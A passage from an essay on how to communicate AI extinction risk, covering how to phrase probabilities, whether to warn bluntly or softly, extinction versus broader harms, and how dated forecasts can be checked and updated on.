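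Few reporters would print all of that. Valentine warns that people who quote a claim usually leave out the explanation, so the most important qualifications should be in the same sentence as the number: "My best guess is a one in ten chance that future AI kills every human being by 2036." The word "future" partly conveys the condition, and "my best guess" gives the basis for the number. A headline writer could still cut both, but would have to do so deliberately.

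A speaker who fears disempowerment should describe that outcome rather than use a broader term. "Humans permanently lose control to AI, even if most of us live" is longer than "existential catastrophe", but someone new to the subject can understand it.

### Blunt or softened

Amodei argues for restraint in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He recalls that some of the least sensible voices became prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and he thinks this made a backlash inevitable. That is his impression rather than a measured effect, and he runs a company that benefits if people stay calm. The argument for bluntness is that softened warnings leave listeners to guess what is meant. Someone who reads only that AI poses "serious risks" has no reason to think of extinction.

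A speaker can state the outcome bluntly in a calm tone. A listener can hardly mistake "kill every human being" for a remark about layoffs. Exclamation marks and comparisons with "Terminator" add fear but no information, and the health research gives little reason to expect extra fear to help. Harford wonders whether Hubinger's post hit a nerve because of its "maniacally cheery exclamation mark", though the post would have meant the same without it.

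### Extinction or wider harm

Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, worries that people who simply believe the extinction warnings will miss other real risks, such as economic upheaval. Benthall adds that mundane losses are far more likely than extinction. Campaigners have a practical reason to agree, because extinction came last in both large message tests.

But a speaker who fears extinction and talks about jobs will attract supporters who want something else. A generous retraining program might satisfy them while leaving the risk of extinction unchanged. If they later learn what the speaker was worried about, they may reasonably feel deceived. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also give little sign that hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Someone worried about both can give each its own sentence and probability, instead of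 combining them as Marks did with "or similarly bad outcomes".

### What happens when the date passes

A near date gets attention, but it can damage the speaker's credibility later. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*, Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that things could already be out of control by the end of 2027. If that doesn't happen, many people will remember the date and forget the "could". The day after Coxon's thread, Newport recalled a former OpenAI engineer who had been certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away. No study seems to have measured how much a missed date harms later warnings about AI.

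Leaving out the date avoids embarrassment, but it also makes the claim impossible to check. Even a dated forecast of extinction is hard to check, because nobody would be alive to confirm it and survival would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose an observer thinks two researchers are equally likely to be right, one who puts the risk at 10% and another who puts it at 0.5%. If everyone is still alive at the deadline, the observer's confidence in the first researcher should fall only from 50% to about 47% (0.9 ÷ 1.895).

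Tetlock's project deals with this partly by also forecasting smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths, which people can observe and learn from. A researcher could similarly name a sign that would change their mind and that critics could check before any catastrophe. For example, the researcher could write, "If people are still doing most AI research themselves at the end of 2029, I will halve my estimate."
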